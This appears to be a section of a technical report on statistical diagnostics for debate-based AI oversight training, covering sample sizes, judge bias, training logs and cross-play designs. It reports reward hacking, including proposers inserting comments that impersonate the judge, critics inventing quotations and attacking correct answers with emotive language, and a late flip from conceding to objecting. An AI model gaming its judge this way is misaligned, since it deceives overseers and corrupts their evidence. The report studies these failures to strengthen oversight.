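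Pairing helps less in games with single votes, because they have plenty of noise within questions. If the two critics' true win rates on the evenly spread questions above have a correlation of 0.9, pairing reduces the requirement from about 4,350 games per cell to about 3,050. If both critics also attack the same written solutions, differences between solutions cancel too, and the developer generates each solution only once. Two proposers cannot share solutions in this way.

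Pairing should work especially well for neighbouring checkpoints, because the same questions tend to be hard for both. Wang compared two training runs that started from one checkpoint on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks. After pairing, the standard error from the choice of questions was about a sixth of the error from randomness in the answers. At that ratio, playing ten games on each question takes about a quarter more games than using a new question every time for the same precision, which makes a small question set less of a handicap. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming questions, Wang estimates that pairing and averaging over repeated answers together reduce the smallest detectable difference from 11 points to between 2 and 4.

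A developer can check these error estimates by comparing a checkpoint with itself. *A Calibrated Instrument* includes such a null test. Both samples come from the same model, so any difference between them must be noise. If many more than 5% of these comparisons look significant, the error bars are too narrow.

### Stopping early

A fixed sample size can waste games when one player is clearly stronger. Developers can save games by checking results as they arrive and stopping once the difference is significant, but this requires a test designed for repeated checks. An ordinary test with a nominal false-alarm rate of 5% has a true rate of about 19% when applied after each of ten equal batches. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) recommends "anytime-valid" thresholds, which keep the false-alarm rate within its nominal limit however often the developer checks.

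One way to build such a test is an e-process, which works like a series of bets. To test whether an attacker wins more than half of its games, the developer starts with an imaginary stake of 1 and before each game bets a fifth of the current stake on the attacker at even odds. If the attacker's true win rate is 50% or less, the stake cannot grow on average, and the probability that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. The developer can therefore stop as soon as the stake reaches 20.

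If the attacker really wins 60% of its games, this takes about 150 games on average, roughly what a fixed test with 80% power would need. At 70%, the same bet takes about 50. At 52%, even a bet of the best size takes around 3,700. *Are We Testing Too Much?* (2026), a survey of cheaper evaluation methods, likewise finds that close comparisons may need almost the full benchmark. The stricter threshold also leaves more comparisons unresolved. In one set of nine between neighbouring models, *Resolution Diagnostics* left five unresolved, one more than with an ordinary test.

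For a converged pair, the developer hopes to find no advantage, so they can reverse the bet and bet against the hypothesis that the attacker wins at least 55% of the time. A stake of 20 rules out an advantage that large for this attacker, but a better attacker might still have one.

Games on the same question are not independent, so they should not be treated as separate bets. *Martingale Doppelgänger-Eval* (2026), which tests how models read financial charts, handles the same kind of problem by betting on the average of each block of related results. In an oversight game, each block would be the games on one question. Repeated checks add little compute, and *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing* (2026) reports that stopping early often saves more than the checks use. Since each game takes less compute when run in a large batch, it makes sense to check after each batch rather than after each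 game.

### The best of many attackers

Exploitability depends on the strongest opponent, so a developer will usually try many attackers and report the best result. That result is biased upward even when each measurement is unbiased. Suppose 20 attackers all have a true win rate of 50% and each plays 400 games. The standard error is 2.5 points, and the largest of 20 independent normal errors is on average 1.87 standard errors above zero. The best attacker will therefore appear to win about 50 + 1.87 × 2.5 = 54.7% of its games. There is also a 40% chance that at least one of the 20 will have a 95% confidence interval entirely above 50%.

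A weak attacker's true win rate normally gives a lower bound on exploitability, but a noisy estimate of that rate may not. The highest of 20 such estimates can easily exceed the true maximum, which could lead a developer to reject a pair of players that had converged. This upward bias grows slowly with the number of attackers, reaching 6.3 points for 100 of them, and is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of games. The same bias occurs within a single attack whenever noisy votes decide which of N outputs to keep.

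The remedy is to play the winning attacker again and report only the new result. Another 400 games add 5% to the compute used to test 20 attackers, and the expected result returns to 50%. The new games should use new questions, because the attacker may have come first through luck with the old ones. Win rates from tests that stopped early should also be measured again with new games, since a test is most likely to stop when the attacker is on a lucky streak.

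Before launching Llama 4, Meta tested 27 private variants on Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard based on votes between pairs of answers. Messing estimates that if a developer published only the highest-scoring of 27 equally good variants there, this kind of selection would add 56 points to the published rating, enough to make an even match look like a 58% win rate. The estimate assumes that one model judge scores each variant with one prompt on about 160 matches.

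Choosing a checkpoint has the same effect as choosing an attacker. Kenton and colleagues used the same validation samples to find the most accurate checkpoint in each training run and to estimate its accuracy. This probably inflates both results, 74.7% for debate and 72.6% for the baseline, although much of the inflation should cancel in the difference between them.

### Errors that more games do not remove

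So far, this section has treated the judge's errors as random. If a judge consistently prefers long answers, playing more games reduces the random error but leaves that bias in place. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, gives an extreme example. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model answered school mathematics questions with little room to reason, judged its own answers without an answer key, and trained on the verdicts. The judge's pass rate rose from 72% to 94%, while true accuracy stayed near 20%. With 1,319 test questions, the sampling error on the pass rate was below one point, but the pass rate was 74 points above the true accuracy.

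Judges also respond to the order of the answers. In Anand's comparisons, a system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first, nearly three times the 3-point difference that takes 4,350 games per cell to detect. A developer can play every game in both orders and average the results if the debate has two identical roles, but not if a proposer plays a critic, because the rules then fix the order. This bias matters less when comparing two critics, because both speak in the same position.

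In Kenton and colleagues' early experiments, which had no word limit, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and soon won on almost every question because the judge favoured long text. The researchers expect this kind of judge hacking by default unless a developer restricts the players.

Whether such a bias counts as a measurement error depends on what the developer wants to know. If the judge favors long critiques, writing them is a better response, and a convergence diagnostic should include the gain. Correcting for the bias would measure a different game from the one the players were trained on. But if the developer wants to know whether the winning answers are correct, the bias leads to wrong conclusions.

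Using several judges helps only with errors that differ between them. Messing had one judge with one prompt score Chatbot Arena matches and calculated 95% confidence intervals in the usual way. With 100 matches, the intervals contained the average of a wider panel of judges and prompts about as often as they should. With 2,000 matches, they contained it only 78% of the time, because the extra matches narrowed the interval around the wrong value. In *CyclicJudge* (2026), differences in how generously judges scored accounted for more than 94% of the variance of benchmark results under the default design. However, Zhou's wrong answers also fooled other models, and judges from three model families unanimously accepted 55% of them.

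Changing the judge's procedure was far more effective. When Zhou required the judge to commit to its own answer before using the one it was judging, the judge accepted 1.2% of the wrong answers instead of 71.9%. This requires a judge that can solve the problem itself, whereas debate is designed for judges that can't.

### Correcting the judge with a small labelled set

If people or an answer key can label some of the games, a developer can estimate how often the judge is wrong and correct for it. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use a formula from medical testing:

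true accuracy = (p̂ + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

Here p̂ is the share of answers the judge accepts, q₁ is the probability that it accepts a correct answer, and q₀ is the probability that it rejects a wrong one. If q₁ = 0.9, q₀ = 0.7 and the judge accepts 60% of the answers, the corrected accuracy is 0.3/0.6 = 50%.

The correction also adds noise, because q₀ and q₁ are estimates. With 200 labels, half of them for correct answers, the margin in this example is about ±9 points even if the judge has scored an unlimited number of games. Narrowing it to ±5 points takes about 640 labels. Lee and colleagues mention a case where about 200 labels give an interval less than 10 points wide, but the estimated accuracy there is zero, and since accuracy can't be negative, the interval has no lower half.

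A more serious problem is that the judge's error rates change as the players train. Before training, Zhou's judge accepted 65% of wrong answers and 96% of correct ones. Correcting the final pass rate of 94% with those rates gives an accuracy of about 92%, but the true accuracy was 20%. The correction fails because the judge by then accepted 91% of wrong answers, an increase that can't be measured using labels from the first checkpoint.

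Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, studied the bias that arises when two models share one set of labels. This bias is proportional to 1/J, where J = q₀ + q₁ − 1, so it is largest for weak judges. On biology questions, one corrected comparison gave the wrong direction with high confidence. Fiedler recommends estimating J separately for each model before trusting a shared correction. For cross-play, that means labelling some games from every pairing the developer wants to compare, because the judge's errors depend on both the proposer and the critic.

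Prediction-powered inference makes fewer assumptions about the judge. As *CollabEval* (Fisch, Deutsch and colleagues, 2026) explains, it averages the judge's scores over a large sample, then adds the average difference between the true scores and the judge's scores on a smaller sample. The result is unbiased even if the judge's scores are poor, provided that the smaller sample comes from the same distribution. It is precise when the two kinds of score usually agree. The paper's own method predicts a model's missing scores from those of related models, such as earlier checkpoints, and narrows confidence intervals by up to 30%.

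The "true" score can come from the careful judge used in training instead of a human, with a quick judge supplying the cheap scores, so that the diagnostic still measures the original game. Suppose a long, careful verdict from a frontier model costs 20 cents, while a small-model game with a quick verdict costs 0.32 cents. About $81 pays for 400 games with careful verdicts and gives a standard error of 2.5 points. If the judges disagree on 10% of games, equally often in each direction, the same money could instead pay for 330 games that both judges score and 4,200 that only the quick judge scores, which would reduce the standard error to 1.9 points.

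This split follows the square-root rule in *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025), which sets the ratio of the number of expensive scores to the number of cheap ones at √(c_cheap·σ_d² / (c_exp·σ_c²)). Here c_cheap and c_exp are the prices of a cheap and an expensive score, σ_d² is the variance of the difference between the two scores, and σ_c² is the variance of the cheap score. If the careful verdict cost only 0.3 cents, about as much as playing the game, the developer would do better to use the careful judge every time.

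## What training logs show without extra games

A run of 100 training steps with 512 debates per step produces 51,200 games, each with a transcript, a verdict and a reward. Analysing these records takes almost no compute compared with playing new games, so a developer can do it at every step. But every game is between the current proposer and the current critic, so the records don't show how either would do against an opponent that training has not produced. The records are more useful for finding particular failures than for confirming an equilibrium.

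### Reward curves

The reward curve shows when a game has become one-sided, as happened when Kenton and colleagues gave their critic no word limit and it won almost every time. One-sided games also produce little learning. Wells and colleagues played eight games on each question and reinforced what a player did in the games that scored above the average of those eight. A proposer that wins 98% of its games has an 85% chance of winning all eight, and then no game scores above the average. The curve can therefore go flat for lack of a training signal, even if either player could still improve a lot.

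A rising reward curve can be just as misleading. In the single-player baseline of Kenton and colleagues, reward kept rising while the proposer's accuracy peaked and then fell. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes the same pattern with a judge that had the true answer in its prompt. The judge's scores rose sharply, but accuracy on the test set peaked early.

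Developers usually guard against a misleading training curve by measuring reward on held-out questions, but this offers little protection against judge hacking. Kenton and colleagues found a much smaller gap between training and validation reward with a model judge than with an answer key. They suggest that a judge's exploitable errors are similar across questions, while mathematical skills are more specific to each question. A proposer that has learned to fool the judge can then fool it on new questions, so validation reward rises along with training reward.

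Most training software also records the gradient norm, which measures how strongly a batch of games pushes on the weights. In the *Gradient Regularization* experiments, it rose when hacking began, so it is a useful warning that needs no extra games. According to the paper, though, it could mislead with some reward functions.

### Judge accuracy on questions with known answers

If some of the questions have known answers, a developer can also check the judge's verdicts against them. J, from the last section, is the judge's acceptance rate for correct answers minus its acceptance rate for wrong ones. It also equals the difference in average reward between the two. While J is positive, training still favours correct answers, even if the judge rejects most of them.

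A judge's accuracy is a poor guide to J. The table shows three hypothetical judges, each assessing a proposer that is right 80% of the time.

| Judge | Accepts correct answers | Accepts wrong answers | Proposer's win rate | Verdicts that are right | J | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 90% | 30% | 78% | 86% | 0.60 | 0.58 |
| Fooled by the proposer | 98% | 95% | 97% | 79% | 0.03 | 0.08 |
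| Fooled by the critic | 20% | 5% | 17% | 35% | 0.15 | 0.16 |

The judge that the proposer has fooled is still right 79% of the time, mostly because it accepts nearly everything and most answers are correct. But it gives the proposer almost no reason to be right. The last column is the Matthews correlation coefficient, the measure that Kenton and colleagues used. It is the correlation between the verdict and the truth:

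MCC = J × √(p(1 − p) / (w(1 − w)))

Here p is the share of answers that are correct and w is the share the judge accepts. MCC is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth.

In the single-player baseline, MCC fell steadily as reward rose. The proposer had learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge or the critic. About 90% of its outputs contained such comments 30% of the way through training, and almost all did at 60%. Under debate, MCC took much longer to fall and accuracy stayed near its peak. Some of that delay may be due to slower learning, because Kenton and colleagues used a quarter of the learning rate for debate and only about half of each batch trained the proposer's solutions.

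By contrast, Wells and colleagues found that the judge's verdicts became less accurate during training while the proposer's accuracy on held-out questions kept rising. In their four-turn game with the Llama judge, the share of right verdicts fell sharply after the first 50 steps, mainly because the judge rejected more and more correct solutions. The critic had learned to attack every solution in harsh, emotive language, whether or not it had found a flaw. The same thing happened more slowly with the stronger Qwen judge. These results come from a single random seed.

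The third judge in the table suggests how accuracy can rise under such a judge. A correct answer usually loses, but a wrong one loses even more often, so training that compares games on the same question still favors correct answers. A developer would have missed the critic's judge hacking by tracking only accuracy, and the single-player baseline's falling accuracy by tracking only reward.

Judge accuracy also rose by 4 percentage points after debate training in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, with no similar gain when a single model argued without an opponent. The debaters argued assigned positions, so the gain could not have come from debaters choosing better answers.

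A small labelled set is enough to detect a collapse but not a gradual decline. With 200 labelled games, 40 of them with wrong answers, the first judge's J has a margin of about ±0.15. A fall from 0.60 to 0.03 would be obvious, but a fall to 0.50 could easily be noise. Most of the uncertainty comes from the small number of wrong answers, which shrinks as the proposer improves. If the proposer were 95% accurate, there would be only 10 wrong answers, and the margin would grow to about ±0.29.

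The labels are also less informative if the developer has used them to tune the judge's prompt. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) reports a judge that matched human labels 80% of the time on the 15 code directories used for tuning, but 51.9% of the time on the full set of 54 repositories. Questions with known answers may also differ from the open-ended questions where debate is most useful, so a stable MCC on mathematics is weak evidence about the judge's errors elsewhere.

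### Response lengths and concessions

A developer can track the length of the judge's responses without labels. Since the judge is frozen, a trend in that length must come from what the players write, provided the judge's prompt, settings and mix of questions stay the same. In Kenton and colleagues' single-player baseline, the judge's responses shrank from about 3,000 words to 500, which a developer could have seen from the token counts alone.

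Shorter responses don't always accompany a fall in accuracy, though. With the weakened judge, responses shrank in all three protocols, including the three-turn debate, which was nearly as accurate as debate with the standard judge. Responses might also shrink because the solutions are clearer and need less checking. A sharp drop in length is a good reason to label some recent games, but it doesn't establish judge hacking by itself.

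The length of the players' responses shows when a critic is winning by writing more. Under a word limit, the critic can look for other ways to influence the judge that its response length doesn't reveal. With a limit of 150 words, Kenton and colleagues' critic used bold text and emphatic language. Against the weakened judge, it invented quotations from the proposer's solution. These tactics are easy to find by reading a few dozen transcripts.

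The concession rate is the share of games in which the critic reports finding no serious flaw. Kenton and colleagues' critic conceded often early in training and rarely later, even when prompted to confirm correct solutions. At its peak, the proposer was correct in about three quarters of games, so a fully honest and accurate critic would have conceded about as often. A concession rate near zero at that accuracy means that most attacks are on correct answers.

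A falling concession rate is what one would expect from a critic approaching its best response, and it doesn't mean that training has failed to converge. The critic earns 1 − r, so it gains nothing by helping the judge accept a correct solution. The falling rate shows that the critic's best response in this game is not honest.

An automated count of concessions must cover the whole debate. In Wells and colleagues' four-turn game, the critic learned to call the solution correct in its first reply and wrong in its last, when the proposer could no longer answer. A count based only on the first reply would record a concession in every such game.

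### The payoff test in prover-estimator debate

Prover-estimator debate seems to support a much stronger conclusion from the same logs. Brown-Cohen and colleagues state that a developer can tell whether training has succeeded by comparing the prover's expected payoff with a known threshold.

The threshold comes from the way the protocol pays the prover. At the start, the estimator gives a probability that the main claim is true, and the protocol draws a yes or no with that probability. The prover earns 1/ρ^(d+1) if the draw matches its own answer. In later rounds, it earns more by correctly predicting whether the estimator's probabilities are too high or too low, and loses by predicting wrongly. An honest prover facing a perfectly truthful estimator therefore earns exactly 1/ρ^(d+1). The theorem has two parts:

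- **Completeness:** some prover earns at least 1/ρ^(d+1) on nearly all questions, whatever the estimator does. This requires that the prover can answer every subclaim and that its decomposition is stable, so that small errors in the subclaims have only a limited effect on the main claim.
- **Soundness:** for every prover, there is an estimator that holds its average payoff to at most (share of correct answers)/ρ^(d+1) + η, where η is a small error term.

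Soundness guarantees only that such an estimator exists. The logs record the payoff R against the estimator that training actually produced. If that estimator could lower the prover's payoff by at most α through switching to its best response, the two bounds combine to give

share of correct answers ≥ ρ^(d+1) × (R − η − α)

With the earlier values of ρ = 4 and d = 3, the threshold is 1/256, or about 0.0039. Suppose the prover earns exactly that much and η is 0.02/256. If the estimator is already playing a best response, the prover is guaranteed to be right at least 98% of the time. If the estimator could still gain α = 0.002, the guarantee falls to about 47%, and if it could gain 0.004, there is no guarantee. But α is the estimator's contribution to exploitability, which is what a convergence diagnostic is meant to measure. The developer can therefore infer success from a payoff at the threshold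 only if they already know that the estimator has nearly converged.

Payoffs away from the threshold are more informative. If the prover earns clearly less than 1/ρ^(d+1), either it could do better or the conditions for completeness don't hold. If it earns more than 1/ρ^(d+1) + η, the estimator must be exploitable by at least the excess, since a best response would not let any prover earn that much. Both conclusions hold even if training has not converged. But near the threshold, an honest prover facing a strong estimator can earn the same as a dishonest prover facing a weak one.

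A low payoff may also come from the subject matter. In Li and colleagues' analysis, a claim supported by two thirds of the published studies has ρ = 4, while a claim that requires all n of its subclaims to be true has ρ = n. An honest prover defending a ten-step proof could therefore miss a threshold set for ρ = 4. Beth Barnes, who first described the obfuscated arguments that the protocol is meant to prevent, raised this limitation in the discussion of *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), which summarizes an earlier version. In her reading, the stability condition excludes any argument in which errors can accumulate.

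The proof gives little help in finding a strong estimator. It constructs one by gradient descent against the correct answers, but Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that nobody can run this procedure because obtaining those answers would take exponential compute. In the same discussion, Jacob Pfau asked whether the existence of such an estimator might be too weak to matter in practice.

Noise is another obstacle. If payoffs have a standard deviation of 0.2 between games, the average payoff over all 51,200 games in a run has a margin of error of ±0.0017, nearly half the threshold. Measuring the average to within a tenth of the threshold would take about a million games, all played between the same pair of checkpoints.

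Li and colleagues' newer protocol avoids the need for a trained opponent. The second debater follows a prescribed strategy: it calculates how strongly the main claim depends on each subclaim, and uses the result to choose one at random for further debate. Whatever the first debater does, a wrong answer loses with probability at least ρ^(−d), so

share of wrong answers ≤ ρ^d × (first debater's loss rate)

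With ρ = 4 and d = 3, about 3,800 independent games without a loss would show with 95% confidence that at most 5% of answers are wrong. If training uses the prescribed opponent, these games are already in the log. The bound assumes that the judge rules correctly on the final subclaims, so it doesn't account for judge hacking there.

### A reported collapse

Guan and Hou (2026) made the main attempt to train language models on prover-estimator debate. In *When Debate Fails*, they report that their players exploited the estimator's weaknesses or collapsed into "non-informative equilibria". They attribute this to a mismatch between the theory's incentives and what gradient-based training can learn.

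The experiments used QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about long passages, and started both players from Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model. Larger commercial models checked the final subclaims. In each of up to 100 iterations, the players held three debates per question in the batch. The estimator trained in every iteration but the prover only in every fifth, so the prover had at most about 20 rounds of updates. Further runs used models with 3 and 8 billion parameters. The largest run took four days to complete 120 iterations, which allowed about 24 rounds of prover updates.

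The logs look more like a failure to learn than a collapse. The prover's KL divergence, which measures how far its outputs have moved from those of the starting model, stayed almost flat. Its average reward was mostly negative or close to zero. Guan and Hou say that a frozen prover would probably have behaved similarly. The estimator's accuracy fluctuated around 0.6 without a clear trend, and in a sample debate from the 3-billion-parameter run its probabilities stayed near 0.5 at every level. Flat training curves don't establish an equilibrium, which would require evidence that neither player could gain by changing its strategy.

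The experiment also departed from the game in the theorem. The estimator learned to minimize its Brier score, the squared difference between its probabilities and the checking model's verdicts, rather than the prover's payoff. The prover's reward was adapted from the theoretical one, so the threshold of 1/ρ^(d+1) doesn't apply directly. The prover's subclaims often drifted from the claim they were meant to support, so it is doubtful that the conditions for completeness held. Guan and Hou call the failures structural rather than a matter of scale, but they also list model size, compute and shallow debates among their limitations. Their results are good evidence that this training set-up failed, but much weaker evidence about whether larger models could learn the game.

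Their logs also show that automated scores can be misleading. In a comparison run without training, some debates had a perfect Brier score of zero because the estimator had failed to give a valid probability, leaving the software nothing to score. Developers should therefore log the share of invalid outputs next to every average. They should also log the KL divergence, which helps distinguish players that have stopped changing from players that never changed.

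## Playing only some of the checkpoint pairings

Cross-play adds games between proposers and critics from different points in training, which the training logs lack. The idea is older than debate training. *Skill Rating for Generative Models* (Olsson, Bhupatiraju and colleagues, 2018) applied it to generative adversarial networks, in which a generator produces artificial data and a discriminator tries to tell them from real data. The paper found that a tournament between one model's past and future versions was a useful measure of its progress. Each of those games takes little more than a pass through each network, so every pairing can be played with little compute, but with language models this can take more compute than the training run.

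### What the full matrix costs

With 20 checkpoints per role, a full matrix has 20 × 20 = 400 cells. Symmetry doesn't reduce that number, because an early proposer against a late critic is a different game from a late proposer against an early critic. At 400 games per cell, which gives each win rate a margin of error of about ±5 percentage points, the matrix takes 160,000 games. At a quarter of a cent each, the games cost $400, compared with an estimated $250 for the 100-step training run that produced the players.

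The table compares this with three designs that use less compute. The offset is the distance between the two players' checkpoints, so an offset of 1 means adjacent checkpoints. As before, the figures exclude the judge. Having the 8-billion-parameter judge write one long verdict per game would roughly double them for the small players.

| Pairings played | Cells | Games | Small players | Kimi K3.1 Pro |
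|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 400 | 160,000 | $400 | $27,200 |
| Offsets 0 and 1 | 58 | 23,200 | $58 | $3,900 |
| Offsets 0, 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 | 158 | 63,200 | $158 | $10,700 |
| Last proposer and last critic against every checkpoint | 39 | 15,600 | $39 | $2,700 |

The band of nearest neighbours has 20 cells on the diagonal and 19 on each side of it. The doubling offsets add 18, 16, 12 and 4 cells on each side. The savings grow with the number of checkpoints. If the developer saved a checkpoint after each of the 100 steps, the full matrix would have 10,000 cells and cost $10,000 with the small players. The band would cost about $300, and doubling offsets up to 64 would cost about $1,250.

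Some of these games may already exist. The diagonal cells pair players from the same checkpoint, and the training log contains 512 such games for every step. These logged games use training questions and repeat each one eight times, so they are a rough substitute for new games on held-out questions.

A developer can also play fewer games per cell and average along the diagonals. To find out whether proposers generally beat critics from one checkpoint earlier, the developer needs only the average of the 19 cells at that offset. With 50 games in each cell, the average has a margin of about ±3 points, and the whole band costs about $7. But an average over the whole run can't show when the improvement stopped.

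### Cross-play in a real debate run

Kenton and colleagues used the nearest-neighbour design on a debate run with a limit of 100 words per critique. Each checkpoint played against itself and against opponents from 5% of training earlier and later. They measured each player's progress by holding the other fixed. Later proposers won more often than earlier ones until about 40% of the way through training, and later critics did better than earlier ones for roughly the first 25%.

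After that, neither pattern was consistent. Kenton and colleagues describe the win rates beyond 40% as "somewhat stable" and see no clear cycling. The proposer's accuracy on validation questions also levelled off at about 40%, which fits the idea that both players had stopped improving.

This heatmap is better evidence that improvement had stopped than a flat self-play win rate, because it would have shown whether both players were improving at the same pace. Its strength depends on the number of games, but the description of the results gives neither the games per cell nor a margin of error. With 100 games per cell, the difference between two cells would have a margin of about ±14 points, so slow improvement after the 40% mark could look like random variation. With several thousand games per cell, the same heatmap would be fairly strong evidence. Games against neighbouring checkpoints also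 can't show how a late player does against a much earlier one, however many are played.

### A cycle that neighbours hide

A simple example shows how much a band can miss. Suppose that neither player makes any lasting progress, and that the proposer's win rate depends only on how far apart the two checkpoints are:

win rate = ½ + a·sin(2π(i − j)/L)

Here i is the proposer's checkpoint, j is the critic's, a is the size of the effect and L is the number of checkpoints in one full cycle. On the diagonal, where i equals j, the win rate is always 50%. Near the diagonal, whichever player has the slightly later checkpoint wins more than half of the games. If only nearby checkpoints play each other, both players therefore seem to improve for ever. The players are even again when their checkpoints are half a cycle apart, and beyond that distance the older checkpoint beats the newer one more often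 than not.

If a = 0.1 and one cycle lasts the whole run (L = 20), the win rate at an offset of one checkpoint, or 5% of training, differs from 50% by 0.1 × sin(18°), or 3.1 points. A cell needs about 1,000 games for a 95% margin that small. Kenton and colleagues' comparison is a little more favourable, because the same critic meets both an earlier and a later proposer. Detecting the 6.2-point difference between those two cells with 80% power takes about 1,000 games in each. A band with that many games per cell would cost about $145 with the small players, and the developer would mistake the cycle for steady improvement.

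In the debate run, a slow cycle should have made both players appear to keep improving after the 40% mark. Kenton and colleagues saw no consistent improvement there, which counts against a large cycle, but they could easily have missed a small one. With 100 games per cell, a 6-point difference in a single row of the heatmap would be smaller than its standard error of 7 points. The difference would show up only in an average over the dozen or so later rows, where the standard error would be about 2 points. The absence of visible cycling is even weaker evidence against a cycle, because with opponents 5% of training apart, old players win again only if the cycle lasts between 5% and 10% of the run or has certain shorter lengths.

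Distant cells are much more informative and need fewer games. At an offset of 16, the example gives 0.1 × sin(288°), so the later player loses by 9.5 points instead of winning. Detecting this loss with 80% power takes about 220 games in a single cell, compared with about 2,050 for a neighbouring cell. The design with doubling offsets has four cells at this offset on each side of the diagonal, and for $100 more than the band it would leave little doubt that old opponents were winning again.

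Doubling offsets can fail to show an old opponent ahead even when there is a cycle. If the cycle repeats every 16 checkpoints, players 8 apart are half a cycle apart and players 16 apart are a whole cycle apart. Both offsets give 50%, and no cell in the design shows an old opponent ahead. The same happens with cycles of 4 or 8 checkpoints. An attentive developer would still notice that the gains between neighbours didn't add up over longer distances. Offsets of 0, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8 and 13 avoid the problem because at least one of them puts the old opponent ahead for every whole-number cycle length from 3 to 25 checkpoints. This design has 196 cells and costs about $200.

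The last design in the table uses the least compute to find this particular cycle, with its 39 cells requiring less than the band. The final proposer beats critics from the second half of the run and loses to most of those from the first half, and the final critic shows the same pattern against old proposers. These cells also test the players that a developer is most likely to deploy, and the strongest old opponent in each set gives a lower bound on how much the final player's rival could gain by switching. But each cell stands alone, so there is no diagonal to average over, and the results do not show whether there are cycles among earlier players.

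None of these designs can find a cycle that fits exactly between the saved checkpoints. If a player cycles through rock, paper and scissors every three steps and the developer saves a checkpoint every three steps, the player will play the same move at every checkpoint and all the cells will show a draw. Saving a few extra checkpoints at irregular intervals guards against this with little overhead.

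Real runs also differ from a sine wave because early checkpoints are usually just worse, so a late player can beat them even if the later part of the run is cycling. In a run like the one above, where improvement stopped at about 40%, the useful comparisons are among the dozen checkpoints after that point, which don't span the longest offsets.

### Why one rating per player cannot show a cycle

Developers often summarize cross-play by giving each checkpoint a single rating. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* did this for its debaters. Every checkpoint debated every other twice on each of 433 questions, switching sides the second time. The results of the 866 debates in each pairing determined the checkpoints' Elo scores, the type of rating used in chess. These scores implied win rates against an average debater from the set of 31% for the first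 checkpoint and 67% for the last.

Elo works with logits, where the logit of a win rate p is log(p/(1 − p)). It assumes that the logit for any pairing is the difference between the two players' ratings. In a game with separate roles, this becomes

logit of the proposer's win rate = proposer's rating − critic's rating

If that holds, the highest-rated critic is the best reply to every proposer, and the highest-rated proposer is the best reply to every critic. These two are then in equilibrium, at least among the checkpoints tested, and no cycle is possible. Using such ratings therefore means assuming there are no cycles, which is what cross-play is meant to test.

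*Re-evaluating Evaluation* (2018) shows that, in games where both players have the same role, Elo ratings can reproduce a set of win rates if and only if the logits around every loop of three players add up to zero. In *VGC-Bench* (Angliss, Cui and colleagues, 2025), 11 programs played competitive Pokémon against each other, with 100 games per pairing. When they all used the same team, an agent trained by fictitious play, meaning against a pool of its own past checkpoints, won 83 games to 17 against a similar agent that had first learned to imitate people. This second agent beat a third, trained by a method called double oracle, by the same score. Given those two results, a single rating per player would predict that the first agent beats the third in 96% of games, but it won only 38%.

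Neither a single pairing nor the ratings show this cycle. The agent that had learned from people had the highest rating of all 11, even though another agent beat it 83 games to 17. The closest result in the cycle, 62 games to 38, has a margin of error of almost ±10 points, so 100 games per pairing were only just enough to show which agent was stronger. Angliss and colleagues also found that the results became more transitive when the agents trained on larger sets of teams.

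With proposers and critics, the smallest loop has four cells. Suppose proposer A wins 60% of its games against critic 1 and 40% against critic 2, while proposer B does the reverse. Critic 2 is the better reply to A, B is the better reply to critic 2, critic 1 is the better reply to B, and A is the better reply to critic 1. Each player wins 50% of its games on average, so all four would have the same rating. If the developer knew which players to test, 400 games in each of the four cells would be enough to find a loop this strong, and would cost $4 in total with the small players.

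A second pair of numbers per player is enough to describe a simple cycle. The sine in the example above can be written as

sin(x − y) = sin x · cos y − cos x · sin y

so each proposer needs only the values sin x and cos x, and each critic sin y and cos y. The method in *Re-evaluating Evaluation* adds 2k numbers of this kind to each player's Elo rating, where a larger k allows more complicated cycles. *On the Limitations of Elo* (2022) drops the separate Elo rating and splits the logits directly into two-number components. According to *Ordinal Potential-based Player Rating* (2023), at most one of these is transitive, while any number can be cyclic.

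Such cycles also occur outside artificial games. Lee and Chen (2025), in *Pairwise Comparisons without Stochastic Transitivity*, fitted a model of this type to professional matches in the strategy game StarCraft II. In the version that predicted results best, more than 70% of groups of three players violated stochastic transitivity. These groups need not be cycles like rock-paper-scissors, because stochastic transitivity also fails when a player does better against the stronger of two opponents than against the weaker one.

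### Choosing the next pairing from the results so far

All the designs above fix the number of games in advance. Some cells need far more games than others, and the developer can't know which ones until play has started. Rowland, Omidshafiei and colleagues (2019), in *Multiagent Evaluation under Incomplete Information*, proposed a method called ResponseGraphUCB, which decides as it goes along:

1. List every comparison that matters, such as whether proposer A or proposer B does better against critic 1.
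2. Keep a confidence interval for the win rate in each cell.
3. Play more games only in cells that belong to an unresolved comparison.
4. Treat a comparison as resolved once the two intervals no longer overlap, and stop when none are left.

The results go into α-Rank, a ranking method that can represent cycles. It models a population that keeps switching to strategies that beat its current one, and scores each strategy by the share of time the population spends on it. In rock-paper-scissors, each move scores one third.

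The number of games the method needs grows roughly as 1/Δ², where Δ is the smallest difference between two cells that it has to compare. This is a serious problem for a convergence diagnostic, because if training has converged, neighbouring checkpoints are equally good, Δ is close to zero, and the method keeps playing the least informative pairings. With exact ties, no method of this kind is guaranteed to stop, so Rowland and colleagues exclude ties from their theory.

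Rowland and colleagues tested the method by simulating games from known win rates. One test used 10 agents that had learned to play soccer, which gave 900 comparisons. The standard versions reached the limit of 100,000 games without resolving every comparison. With the small debaters, that many games would cost $250, as much as training them. A matrix of 20 proposers and 20 critics has 7,600 comparisons. When the researchers required very high confidence, some versions used most of their games on a few pairings and got many of the others wrong. Accepting a higher risk of error in each comparison reduced the total number of errors.

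A more practical version would stop once the intervals are narrow enough, even if they still overlap slightly. In randomly generated games, a relaxed rule like this needed about a tenth as many games as the other versions, but it no longer guaranteed correct results. For an oversight game, the developer could decide that differences below 3 points don't matter, start with 100 games in each cell of a spaced design, and add games only where the interval includes both zero and a difference of at least 3 points. A limit on the games per cell would keep close pairings from using up the budget.

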